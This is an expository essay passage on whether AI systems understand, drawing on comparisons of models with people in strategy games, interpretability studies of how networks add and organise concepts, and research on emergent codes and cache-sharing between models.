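This reply works against people who think understanding requires the human method or human tissue, but not against an enactivist, who requires a knower to have needs of its own. She can grant that the network adds reliably by a general method and still deny that this amounts to understanding. In her view, comparing procedures while setting aside the organism leaves out what matters. Behavioural tests cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about how the system behaves.

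### People and models in 2026

Recent studies have compared people with models on a larger scale, and some measure more than the number of right answers. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues' *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) examines mentalization, which is inferring what others believe and intend and using it to guide one's own choices. Models often do well on written stories about what a character believes, but small changes to such stories have made them fail, so the researchers had 251 people and 2,099 agents play games against an opponent. Each agent was a separate run of one of four models.

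In the first game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice when the employer doesn't inspect. The participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that tracked the participant's choices and accounted for its own influence on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.545 per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371, because it shirked about 95% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing, its average rose to 0.556.

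The same instruction also raised the scores of DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had recorded each model's predictions about the opponent. GPT-4.1's were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse than chance. Across the groups, participants who switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. The instruction may therefore have helped DeepSeek's model and Gemini largely by breaking up a rigid habit, rather than by making them think about the opponent, and this could not have been seen from the scores alone.

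The second game was rock-paper-scissors. For the language models, the letters J, Q and Z replaced the usual names of the moves. The opponent was a program that reasoned at one of three depths. At the simplest, it did not model the other player. At the next, it predicted the player's move, and at the deepest, it allowed for the player's predictions about it. As the opponent became more sophisticated, people scored slightly worse, while GPT-5 scored better and beat the human average at every depth.

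The conditions favoured GPT-5. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them, and people had three seconds to choose while the models had no time limit. The researchers acknowledge the difference in access to past rounds and say that removing it would strengthen their claims. This is the reverse of the mismatch that Lampinen found, and the same caution applies. The result shows that GPT-5 could adapt to a sophisticated opponent when given a written record, but not that people would do worse if they had the same record and time to study it.

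Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of strategy to the players' moves. The model that best described people, and also DeepSeek, assumes that a player keeps revising an estimate of how deeply the opponent is thinking. DeepSeek nevertheless played worse than people did. A simpler model was best for GPT-5, but only because the method penalises complexity, since the model that best described people fitted GPT-5's moves equally well. In this game, resembling people was therefore not linked to playing well. The fitted models also only summarise choices. In the first game, the best-fitting model for GPT-5 predicted that it would change its choice in about 43% of rounds, but it did so in 53%, so the model did not capture everything GPT-5 was doing.

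These models were current between August and October 2025. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, instead tested how closely newer models reproduce human answers, right or wrong. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and ran them on 50 models, the latest from April 2026. The experiments covered everyday reasoning, such as how a stack of objects will fall, what someone is trying to do, or who deserves blame for an accident. For each experiment they computed R², which is 1 if the average answers of people and the model rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

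| Material | Best model | One half of the human participants against the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models came closer to people, but progress was much slower than on mathematics and programming. To check that errors in the conversion did not explain the gap, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers agreed with the original human answers at 0.84, against 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also checked whether models were reciting published results. Gemini could name the source paper from the materials in 29 of 175 cases, but how close its title guesses were was not significantly related to how well it matched people.

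The 0.59 figure does not measure understanding, because many of these questions have no correct answer, and a thoughtful alien might assign blame differently from a human. Treating every departure from the human average as a defect would show the anthropocentric bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe. But the departures are not all signs of an equally good alien method either. In the eleven experiments that had correct answers, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference too small to be significant. Gemini tended to match people best where its accuracy compared best with theirs. Eleven experiments are few, but they do not support the idea that the model differs from people because it reasons better.

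### What behaviour can establish in each kind of subject

Experimenters have got their strongest results with animals by controlling the signal or what its receivers could perceive. This lets them show that receivers use information, and what the information is about, as they did with bees and chickens. They find it much harder to show that an animal follows a general rule, because most animals have few signals and nobody can coin a new one and explain it to them. An animal's failure is also hard to interpret, since the animal may not care about the task. Communicative intentions are even harder to demonstrate. An ape that waits for a response and tries another gesture when none comes is probably pursuing a goal, but this does not show that it wants its audience to recognise the goal, as Grice's account requires.

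When researchers study our close relatives, they can draw on evidence from outside the experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to suppose that they inherited the behaviour and its mechanism from a common ancestor than that each evolved them separately. This inference can fail, but it makes a chimpanzee's gesture stronger evidence of a humanlike mechanism than the same movement in a robot. The outside evidence is stronger still for people who take psychological tests, because experimenters assume, usually with good reason, that one person's memory, attention and motives work much like another's.

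Language models have no such relatives, but the test that is hard to run on tits is easy to run on them. An experimenter can invent the verb "to grim", ask what a "bad grimmer" is, and do the same with a thousand other invented words. A model that answers correctly cannot have memorised those phrases. Enough tests of this kind can establish that, within the range tested, the model has a general ability and does not only repeat its training text.

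Repeating a test on one model helps less than it appears to, because a hundred runs are more like one person tested a hundred times than like a hundred people. Sohail and colleagues found so little variation among agents of the same model that they could relate differences in strategy to differences in behaviour only for the human players. A model's training on human writing also remains a reason for caution, as in Block's argument about imitation.

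Behaviour is also not enough to identify the method behind it. Different procedures can produce the same choices in a game, as the equally good fits for GPT-5 show. Pfungst could find out how Hans got his answers by changing what the horse could see, because they could reach him in only a few ways. A language model may have learned any number of shortcuts in training, and an experimenter can rule out only the ones she thinks of.

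## Mechanisms found inside language models

Pfungst could not look inside Clever Hans, but researchers can record every number inside a language model while it processes a sentence, change any of those numbers, and run the sentence again. This lets them find out whether a system can be generally good at a task by a method that no known creature uses, and one clear case would refute mechanistic chauvinism.

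### Finding a mechanism and testing it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers identify the computations inside a neural network and test their findings by intervening on those computations. They often begin with two phrases that differ in one respect. "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". A researcher gives the model both phrases and compares the activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce. Many neurons may respond differently to the two phrases without affecting the verb. To find the ones that do affect it, she runs the first phrase again and replaces one neuron's activation with its value from the second. If "is" becomes more likely, that neuron helps determine the verb.

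Large models have millions of neurons, so researchers often estimate the effect of every such replacement at once. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, use a method with the name attribution patching, which gives each neuron *i* a score:

scoreᵢ = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the sentences and also affects the answer. The formula treats the effect as proportional to the size of the change, which is only roughly true, so Han and colleagues then carried out the replacements on the highest-scoring neurons.

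### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out one mechanism almost completely in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a tiny transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is called modular addition. A 12-hour clock does it with 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. There are 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It soon memorised those but did very badly on the others. After many more rounds of training on the same sums, it began to get the others right too.

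The model had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a clock face, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Their sum is 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Adding becomes rotation, and the remainder needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the start.

The network stores an angle as its sine and cosine, and it combines two angles in accordance with identities from school trigonometry:

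cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. This cosine is 1 if the two angles match and smaller otherwise. On the clock, 3 scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87, so a little noise could produce a wrong answer. The network reduces this danger by using several dials that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second dial moves 150 degrees per hour. After full turns are removed, 7 is at 330 degrees on this dial and 8 is at 120. These add up to 450, or 90 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 3, while 2 and 4 are each 150 degrees away from it.

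| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With both dials, the correct answer leads the closest wrong answers by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely had five dials.

To test this account, they removed the patterns of activity corresponding to the five dials, and the network could no longer do the sums. When they kept those patterns and removed the others, it did slightly better than with all of them intact. They also found that the rotation mechanism had been growing gradually during the long period when the network seemed only to have memorised its training sums.

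Millière and Rathkopf asked readers to imagine a strange but general adder, and one exists, at least for this kind of addition. No creature is known to add numbers this way. The closest biological parallel may be in fruit flies. In 2022, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon reported that a fly works out its direction of travel by representing directions as waves of activity across its neurons and adding the waves. This is a precedent for some of the network's trigonometry, but not for using it to add numbers. Whether the network can add does not depend on this precedent.

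There is also evidence of rotation outside toy examples like Nanda's network, which could perform only one task. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues that found circular arrangements of the weekdays and months inside full language models. The models used these circles for modular arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Saturday.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

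In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". Because single neurons are hard to interpret, they built a substitute for parts of the network from units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They followed how features influenced one another from the question to the answer, then checked parts of the account by suppressing features in the original model.

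Researchers found that a language model added two numbers along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92. The other handles only the last digits, using the equivalent of a table entry for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The schoolbook method works from right to left and carries a 1, but neither path carries anything. If the model picks the number with the right ending that is nearest to its estimate, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 92 would lead to 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is wrong by ten.

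When the researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the model's report has little to do with how it reached the result. This is not very surprising, because a model learns to explain addition from text in which people explain it, learns to produce correct sums by predicting what comes after the equals sign, and nothing in pretraining makes its explanation match its method.

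The mismatch is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its method as evidence about its mechanism, but it gives little reason to conclude that the model cannot add. Dehaene and Naccache compare the mismatch with choice blindness in people. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Although they had been able to choose, many did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

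### A general method or many narrow rules

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that Claude has a method of addition. The path for last digits is a table, and the path for estimates might be a collection of rules about which ranges of numbers produce which ranges of sums. Nikankin and colleagues reported something like this in several other language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Many of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic responded to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and the researchers called the combination a "bag of heuristics". On this reading, the model has many rules of thumb that happen to cover the usual cases.

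A method made of narrow rules can still be general. Schoolchildren memorise a table of single-digit sums, and their method is general because the procedure for combining those sums works for numbers of any length. Claude's last-digit table also works for whole numbers of any length, but its estimate is harder to extend. For two seven-digit numbers, an estimate within 5 of the true sum would have to be accurate to roughly one part in a million. Together, the two paths therefore seem to be a fairly general method for small numbers but a poor one for large numbers, unless the model has other mechanisms for those.

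Several tests could show how general such a mechanism is. The cleanest is to keep most sums out of training, as Nanda and colleagues did, but this is impractical for a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers can instead test such a model on long numbers. There are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, so a randomly chosen sum has almost certainly never appeared in the training text.

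Another test is whether the same parts do the same job in other contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside explicit sums. One case was a journal citation, where the year of publication can be worked out from the volume number and the year the journal began. A rule that only recognised the string "36+59" could not have helped there.

A proposed mechanism should also predict mistakes. If Claude adds by using one path to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, damage to the first should produce answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten, and damage to the second should produce answers of about the right size with the wrong last digit. If Claude had only memorised the answers, there would be no particular reason to expect these errors.

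### How interpretability results mislead

Researchers often study a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue. Pierucci and colleagues report experiments by Menon and colleagues in which such features matched recognisable properties of the input but had limited effect on the model's computation. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that the model uses a feature, and researchers have to test this by altering the feature and observing the effect. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the autoencoder.

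Interventions can mislead as well. The obvious way to remove a neuron's contribution is to set its activation to zero, but the neuron may never take that value on real text. If so, the rest of the network receives unfamiliar input and may fail for that reason rather than because it lacks the neuron's information. To avoid this, Han and colleagues mostly used values from a matched alternative sentence.

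Published examples are also selected from the cases in which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues said that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it describes the substitute network, which only approximates the original. The account of 36 plus 59 is one of these selected examples, but it is probably right in outline because the interventions support it.

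The way researchers search models also affects any comparison with brains. Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers usually start with a human concept, such as sentiment or deception, and look for a counterpart in the model. They therefore find familiar concepts more often than they would in an unbiased sample. Two studies published in the summer of 2026 that found organisation like the human brain's inside language models both began with ideas from neuroscience.

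### A division of labour like the brain's

In the human brain, different networks of regions support language, formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about other people's minds, and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether language models divide the work similarly. They tested six models on 46 tasks from these four domains. In one physical task, the model had to say whether a hollow rubber duck would float or sink, with an alternative question about an iron chain.

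For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of the neurons that supported the correct answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons the tasks shared divided by the number in at least one of their two sets. Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and two from different domains by 3.0%. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without access to the domain labels, largely recovered the four domains. This reduces the worry that the researchers found their categories only because they had looked for them.

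They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain, and by an average of 2.5 when they came from different domains.

| Neurons from | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
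| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The other drops may overstate the neurons' importance, because the replacement values came from a question with a different answer, so they pushed the model towards a mistake as well as removing information. When the researchers used each neuron's average activation instead in one model, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Both were still larger than the drops across domains. The domains are clearly separated only among the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

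Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, so the models may have grouped them only by topic. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a small early model that can process words for people and objects but failed their reasoning tasks. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a question. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The division between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to accompany the ability to do the tasks.

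Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. Predicting the last pages of a detective novel requires reasoning about motives, bullets and logic at once, and if all three used the same neurons, learning about one could spoil what the network has learnt about another. According to another theory, brains have specialised regions to save energy. But training a language model does not penalise it for using more neurons, so energy cannot be the whole explanation if models specialise too.

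The study compares its result with the wings of bats and birds, which evolved separately because flying requires something like a wing. Bats did not learn to fly from birds, but language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text may carry traces of how human brains divide up their work. The mapping to the brain is also partly hypothetical, because many of the 46 tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner. The study is good evidence that models have specialised parts, but weaker evidence that any intelligent system would have the same ones.

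### A workspace for concepts the model can report

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, identify this availability with consciousness. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

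They started from what the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a slight change in the model's internal state at one layer would affect its final state at that point in the text and at later points:

J = average of (change in final state ÷ change in present state)

They averaged over 1,000 prompts so that J reflects what a state generally makes the model likely to output, rather than what the model happens to output in one context. They then used J to derive a direction for every token, and pushing in that direction makes the token more likely. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states that can be made by combining a small number of these directions. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

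The model reasons with the concepts the lens finds, as well as reporting them. The reasoning is the more interesting finding, because the lens picks out reportable concepts by design. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became "6". In 50 questions of this kind, such a swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

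The model seems to use the animal to find the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the ant direction had worked because it already contained a little of the number 6, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also used a different method to find the model's representation of an unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they held the J-space fixed so that the concept could not re-enter it, the success rate for the outside part fell to 6%.

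Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in a model's J-space in the same way across several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. No single change could alter all these answers consistently if the model had a separate narrow rule for each question about France, as the sceptic suggests. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Chance would almost never produce so many correct answers, but the failures are too common for the J-space to fully explain the model's answers.

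The result for number words may help explain Claude's false account of its addition. If a model adds small numbers mostly outside the J-space, it would have little access to the steps when someone asks about them. But the researchers note that the result could instead mean that the model's number representations do not line up with the directions the lens uses. Some arithmetic does appear in the J-space. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens found 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Perhaps the model can report the results of steps but not how it performs them.

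Other tasks hardly use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed line widths, it has to count characters to know where to break the line, but the count appears in the J-space only if someone asks for it. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks. With most of the J-space suppressed, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

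Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space closely parallels the human workspace, but they list several differences. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, whereas information moves through a transformer in one direction for each token, though successive layers and tokens might do a similar job. They expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The J-space also seemed at first to hold about 25 tokens, far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind, but later analysis suggested that those tokens express about six distinct ideas.

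Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space has "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They fed the model mixtures of two country names. In the early layers the internal state varied smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network it switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache count this in the theory's favour but think that ignition still needs a fuller demonstration. They are not neutral judges, since Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited their comments and that their model inspired much of the work.

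If the result holds, two very different structures would do a similar job, as Putnam's theory allows. The result would also weaken any version of the argument from precedent in which F is a general way of organising information. It would not affect versions in which F is a body or needs of one's own, and Dehaene and Naccache stress that Claude has no body.

### Plato, Aristotle and the maps inside models

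If models resemble brains in some respects, perhaps all capable learners come to represent the world in the same way. A model can learn part of such a representation from text alone. For example, Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model trained only on written chess moves, in which Karvonen found an encoding of the whole board.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Pierucci and colleagues summarise as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's view that a single reality lies behind changing appearances. One test is to give photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. If the two models represent the world similarly, photographs that lie close together in the first should have captions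 that lie close together in the second. Huh and colleagues found that the representations of better language models matched those of image models more closely, though even the best match was far from complete.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić objected that common measures of similarity inflate the scores of large models. A large network describes each photograph or caption with thousands of numbers, so with a limited set of examples, even unrelated networks can appear similar. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, measuring how similar the models still appeared, and counting only agreement above that level. Most of the evidence for a shared global structure then disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

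Present evidence suggests that the internal representations of different models largely match in which items they place closest together, but differ in how they arrange those items overall.

The strong hypothesis implies that learners with very different access to the world arrive at the same representation of it, which would have been a serious problem for anyone who thinks that understanding requires a body. The weaker one is less of a problem, and even the agreement about neighbours may come partly from people, who chose what to photograph and what to mention in the caption. A fairer test would compare models trained on measurements that nobody had selected for human interest. The hypotheses also concern only agreement between models, so they leave open whether people could understand the shared representations, which might include distinctions for which we have no concept.

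### Looking for a representation without a human counterpart

No one seems to have established that a language model uses a representation that no human concept captures. Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples, although they have every reason to cite a real one, and say that interpretability research has so far found almost only familiar concepts. They also think this may reflect how researchers search. The Jacobian lens, for example, gives its results as words, so it could not display anything that has no word. Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space, but that is not a sign of alien concepts, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the features there deal largely with grammar and bookkeeping.

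The rotating adder's method was unfamiliar, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can understand it. Researchers have so far found unfamiliar methods, but no concepts that people cannot grasp.

The closest example of the second may come from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learnt by playing itself and saw no human games. They searched it for internal patterns that could explain its moves and were missing from human experts' play. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, and the grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. The grandmasters had apparently lacked some of AlphaZero's concepts and partly learnt them.

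Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers who find a recurring pattern they cannot interpret should fix their method and test the pattern on new data. If Z is the strength of the pattern and Y is some measurable feature of the output, they would check whether changing Z changes Y:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Researchers would also have to make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will affect the output somehow. If a pattern passes these tests, the model uses it. The pattern may be a representation without a human counterpart if people's descriptions of it remain poor or keep changing while its effects stay the same.

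Researchers could measure how poor the descriptions are by having volunteers use them to predict which new sentences will activate the pattern. The chess study suggests a harder test, in which people see many examples and have their guesses corrected. If they learn to sort new sentences as the model does, they have acquired the concept or something close to it, even if they cannot define it. If they never learn, that is stronger evidence that people cannot grasp the concept, though better teaching might still succeed.

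Researchers may also fail to describe a pattern because it mixes familiar features. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by overlapping them, so a pattern that responds to broken promises and to certain chords in music might be two ordinary features that the researchers failed to separate. To rule this out, they would have to try to change the pattern's effect on promises without changing its effect on chords. If they succeeded, that would show that the pattern combines two familiar concepts.

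## Communication between artificial systems

People may struggle to interpret a pattern inside a language model, but another model can sometimes use it directly. Artificial systems can also develop their own codes and merge what they have learnt, sometimes in ways that no known animal can. It isn't always clear whether this counts as communication, which in the broad sense requires a receiver that uses the signals. Information can also pass without being used. For example, sunlight that fades a curtain leaves a record of the weather, but the curtain doesn't use it. Copying differs from both, because it reproduces a file's contents on another computer even if neither computer ever opens the file.

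### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. They show how a code can arise between parties who have no language they could use to agree on one. In a simple version, a sender can see whether it is raining and a receiver cannot. The sender shows a red or a blue card, and the receiver then fetches an umbrella or sunglasses. Both get a point if the receiver fetches the item that suits the weather.

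The sender can follow four rules: red for rain and blue for sun, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The receiver also has four. If rain and sun are equally likely, 12 of the 16 combinations succeed half the time and two always fail. The remaining two always succeed:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| One code | red, umbrella | blue, sunglasses |
| The other code | blue, umbrella | red, sunglasses |

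Neither code is better than the other, but once the players have settled on one, neither can gain by changing alone.

The players don't need foresight to get there. Suppose the sender is just two boxes, one for rain and one for sun, each with a red and a blue card inside. The receiver is a box for each colour, each with an umbrella token and a sunglasses token. Every move is a random draw, and after a success, each box used gets its token back plus another of the same kind. At first the boxes succeed half the time. If the first round happens to be rain, red, umbrella, the chance of success the next time it rains becomes:

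(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61%

The chance on a sunny day falls to about 42%, because red now tends to produce an umbrella. The average rises only slightly, to 51.4%, but further successes add to it. Mathematicians have proved that with two equally likely states, this process leads to a perfect code in the long run.

The red card now carries information in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, because seeing it changes the probability of rain. The receiver's behaviour depends on the card, so this is communication in the broad sense. On Grice's account nobody means anything by the card, because boxes have no intentions. On teleosemantics the card does have a meaning, because past successes in the rain explain why the sender still shows red for rain, and red on a sunny day is therefore an error. Hardly anyone would say that the boxes understand the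 weather, so if teleosemantics is right, a signal can have a meaning without either party understanding it.

### A code with long words for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural networks would develop the same pattern. A speaker network received one of 1,000 arbitrary items and produced a message, and a listener network had to identify the item from the message. The most common item came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousandth as often. Training rewarded the networks only for correct identification.

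In the runs that the researchers analysed, the networks identified more than 99% of the items, but they used their longest messages for the most common ones. With an alphabet of 40 symbols and a limit of 30 symbols per message, nearly every message was close to the limit:

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |
| English, 1,000 most common words | 3.7 |
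| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.4 |

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages. But the long messages that trained speakers produced put untrained listeners into more widely separated internal states than other codes did, which made those messages easier to tell apart. Long messages therefore helped the listener and cost the speaker nothing. The researchers then made length costly by adding it to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

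total cost = identification error + α × message length

With α at 0.5, the most common items got the shortest messages. When the penalty was too large, the networks failed to develop a working code.

According to *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), later work restored the human pattern by giving networks biases modelled on how people speak and listen. For instance, Rita and colleagues used a "lazy" speaker that avoided long messages and an "impatient" listener that tried to identify the item as early as possible.

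The networks' strange code seems to result from what their training penalized rather than from a strange kind of mind. Chaabouni and colleagues mention an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort. They cite a large survey of human and animal communication that found no code with the reversed pattern. Using that survey to predict which codes could work would have wrongly ruled out the networks' code.

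Unlike Bender and Koller's octopus, the listener learned in training which item each message stood for. But the items had no properties and no relations to one another, and every item appeared in training, so a listener could do everything the game required by memorising 1,000 pairs. If understanding has to support correct use in new cases, this game could not test for it.

### Sending internal states instead of words

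As a language model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, a key and a value. Roughly, the key affects how much later tokens draw on this one, and the value is what they get from it. The model stores these lists in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. When two models work together, one usually writes a message, and the other reads it and builds its own cache from the words.

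In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) leave out the message. Both models read the same question, and a smaller network, the fuser, uses their two caches to compute an adjustment to the receiver's:

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

This happens layer by layer, and a trained switch turns the adjustment off at layers where it doesn't help. The receiver then writes its answer from the new cache. Only the fuser changes during training. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a small receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, answered correctly with an even smaller sender:

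| Test | Receiver alone | With a text message | With the sender's cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 39.2 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 41.0 | 49.5 | 54.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 35.5 | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| C-Eval (examinations in Chinese) | 32.0 | 35.9 | 41.8 |

With three senders, the average advantage over text ranged from 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points. With one sender, answering a question on the general knowledge test took about 0.45 seconds instead of 1.6, because the sender did not have to write anything.

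The comparison with text is not quite fair, because the fuser had been trained on 500,000 examples and the text method had no such training. A control by Fu and colleagues suggests that this training matters a good deal. The receiver alone averaged 37.0% on the four tests. The average rose to 48.0% with a different model as the sender and to 46.4% with a second copy of the receiver, so most of the gain did not depend on using a different model.

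A better test of communication is to give the receiver a cache from an unrelated example and see whether it does worse. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, showed the sender four invented facts such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", then asked the receiver which of the four names went with a certain word. The receiver was almost always right when the facts were in its own prompt. It was right 23.0% of the time when it got the sender's cache through a released Cache-to-Cache fuser, and 22.7% of the time with a cache from an unrelated example. Both results are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they detected no transfer of the facts.

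This does not show that the gains on ordinary tests were spurious, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim it does. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) explain in *Latent Cache Flow* that Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have the same text, so the test required something the method was not designed to do.

Cheng and colleagues got a very different result with LatentMAS, a system in which sender and receiver are copies of one model and the sender's cache goes in front of the receiver's. With the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender had read irrelevant facts instead, the receiver got 24% right. When the researchers substituted the cache from another example, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched that example's facts, which shows that it was using what was in the cache.

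However, the same receiver scored 93.7% on school mathematics problems, which it could solve alone, with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical examination questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered its score by 14.7 points, but using the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. Having a normal cache helped, but it hardly mattered which one. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that information passed from one model to another.

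Evidence is mixed on whether artificial systems communicate better by sharing caches than by exchanging text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports a system that beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 comparisons when the receiver lacked the sender's context. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which exchanging internal states matched text but never beat it.

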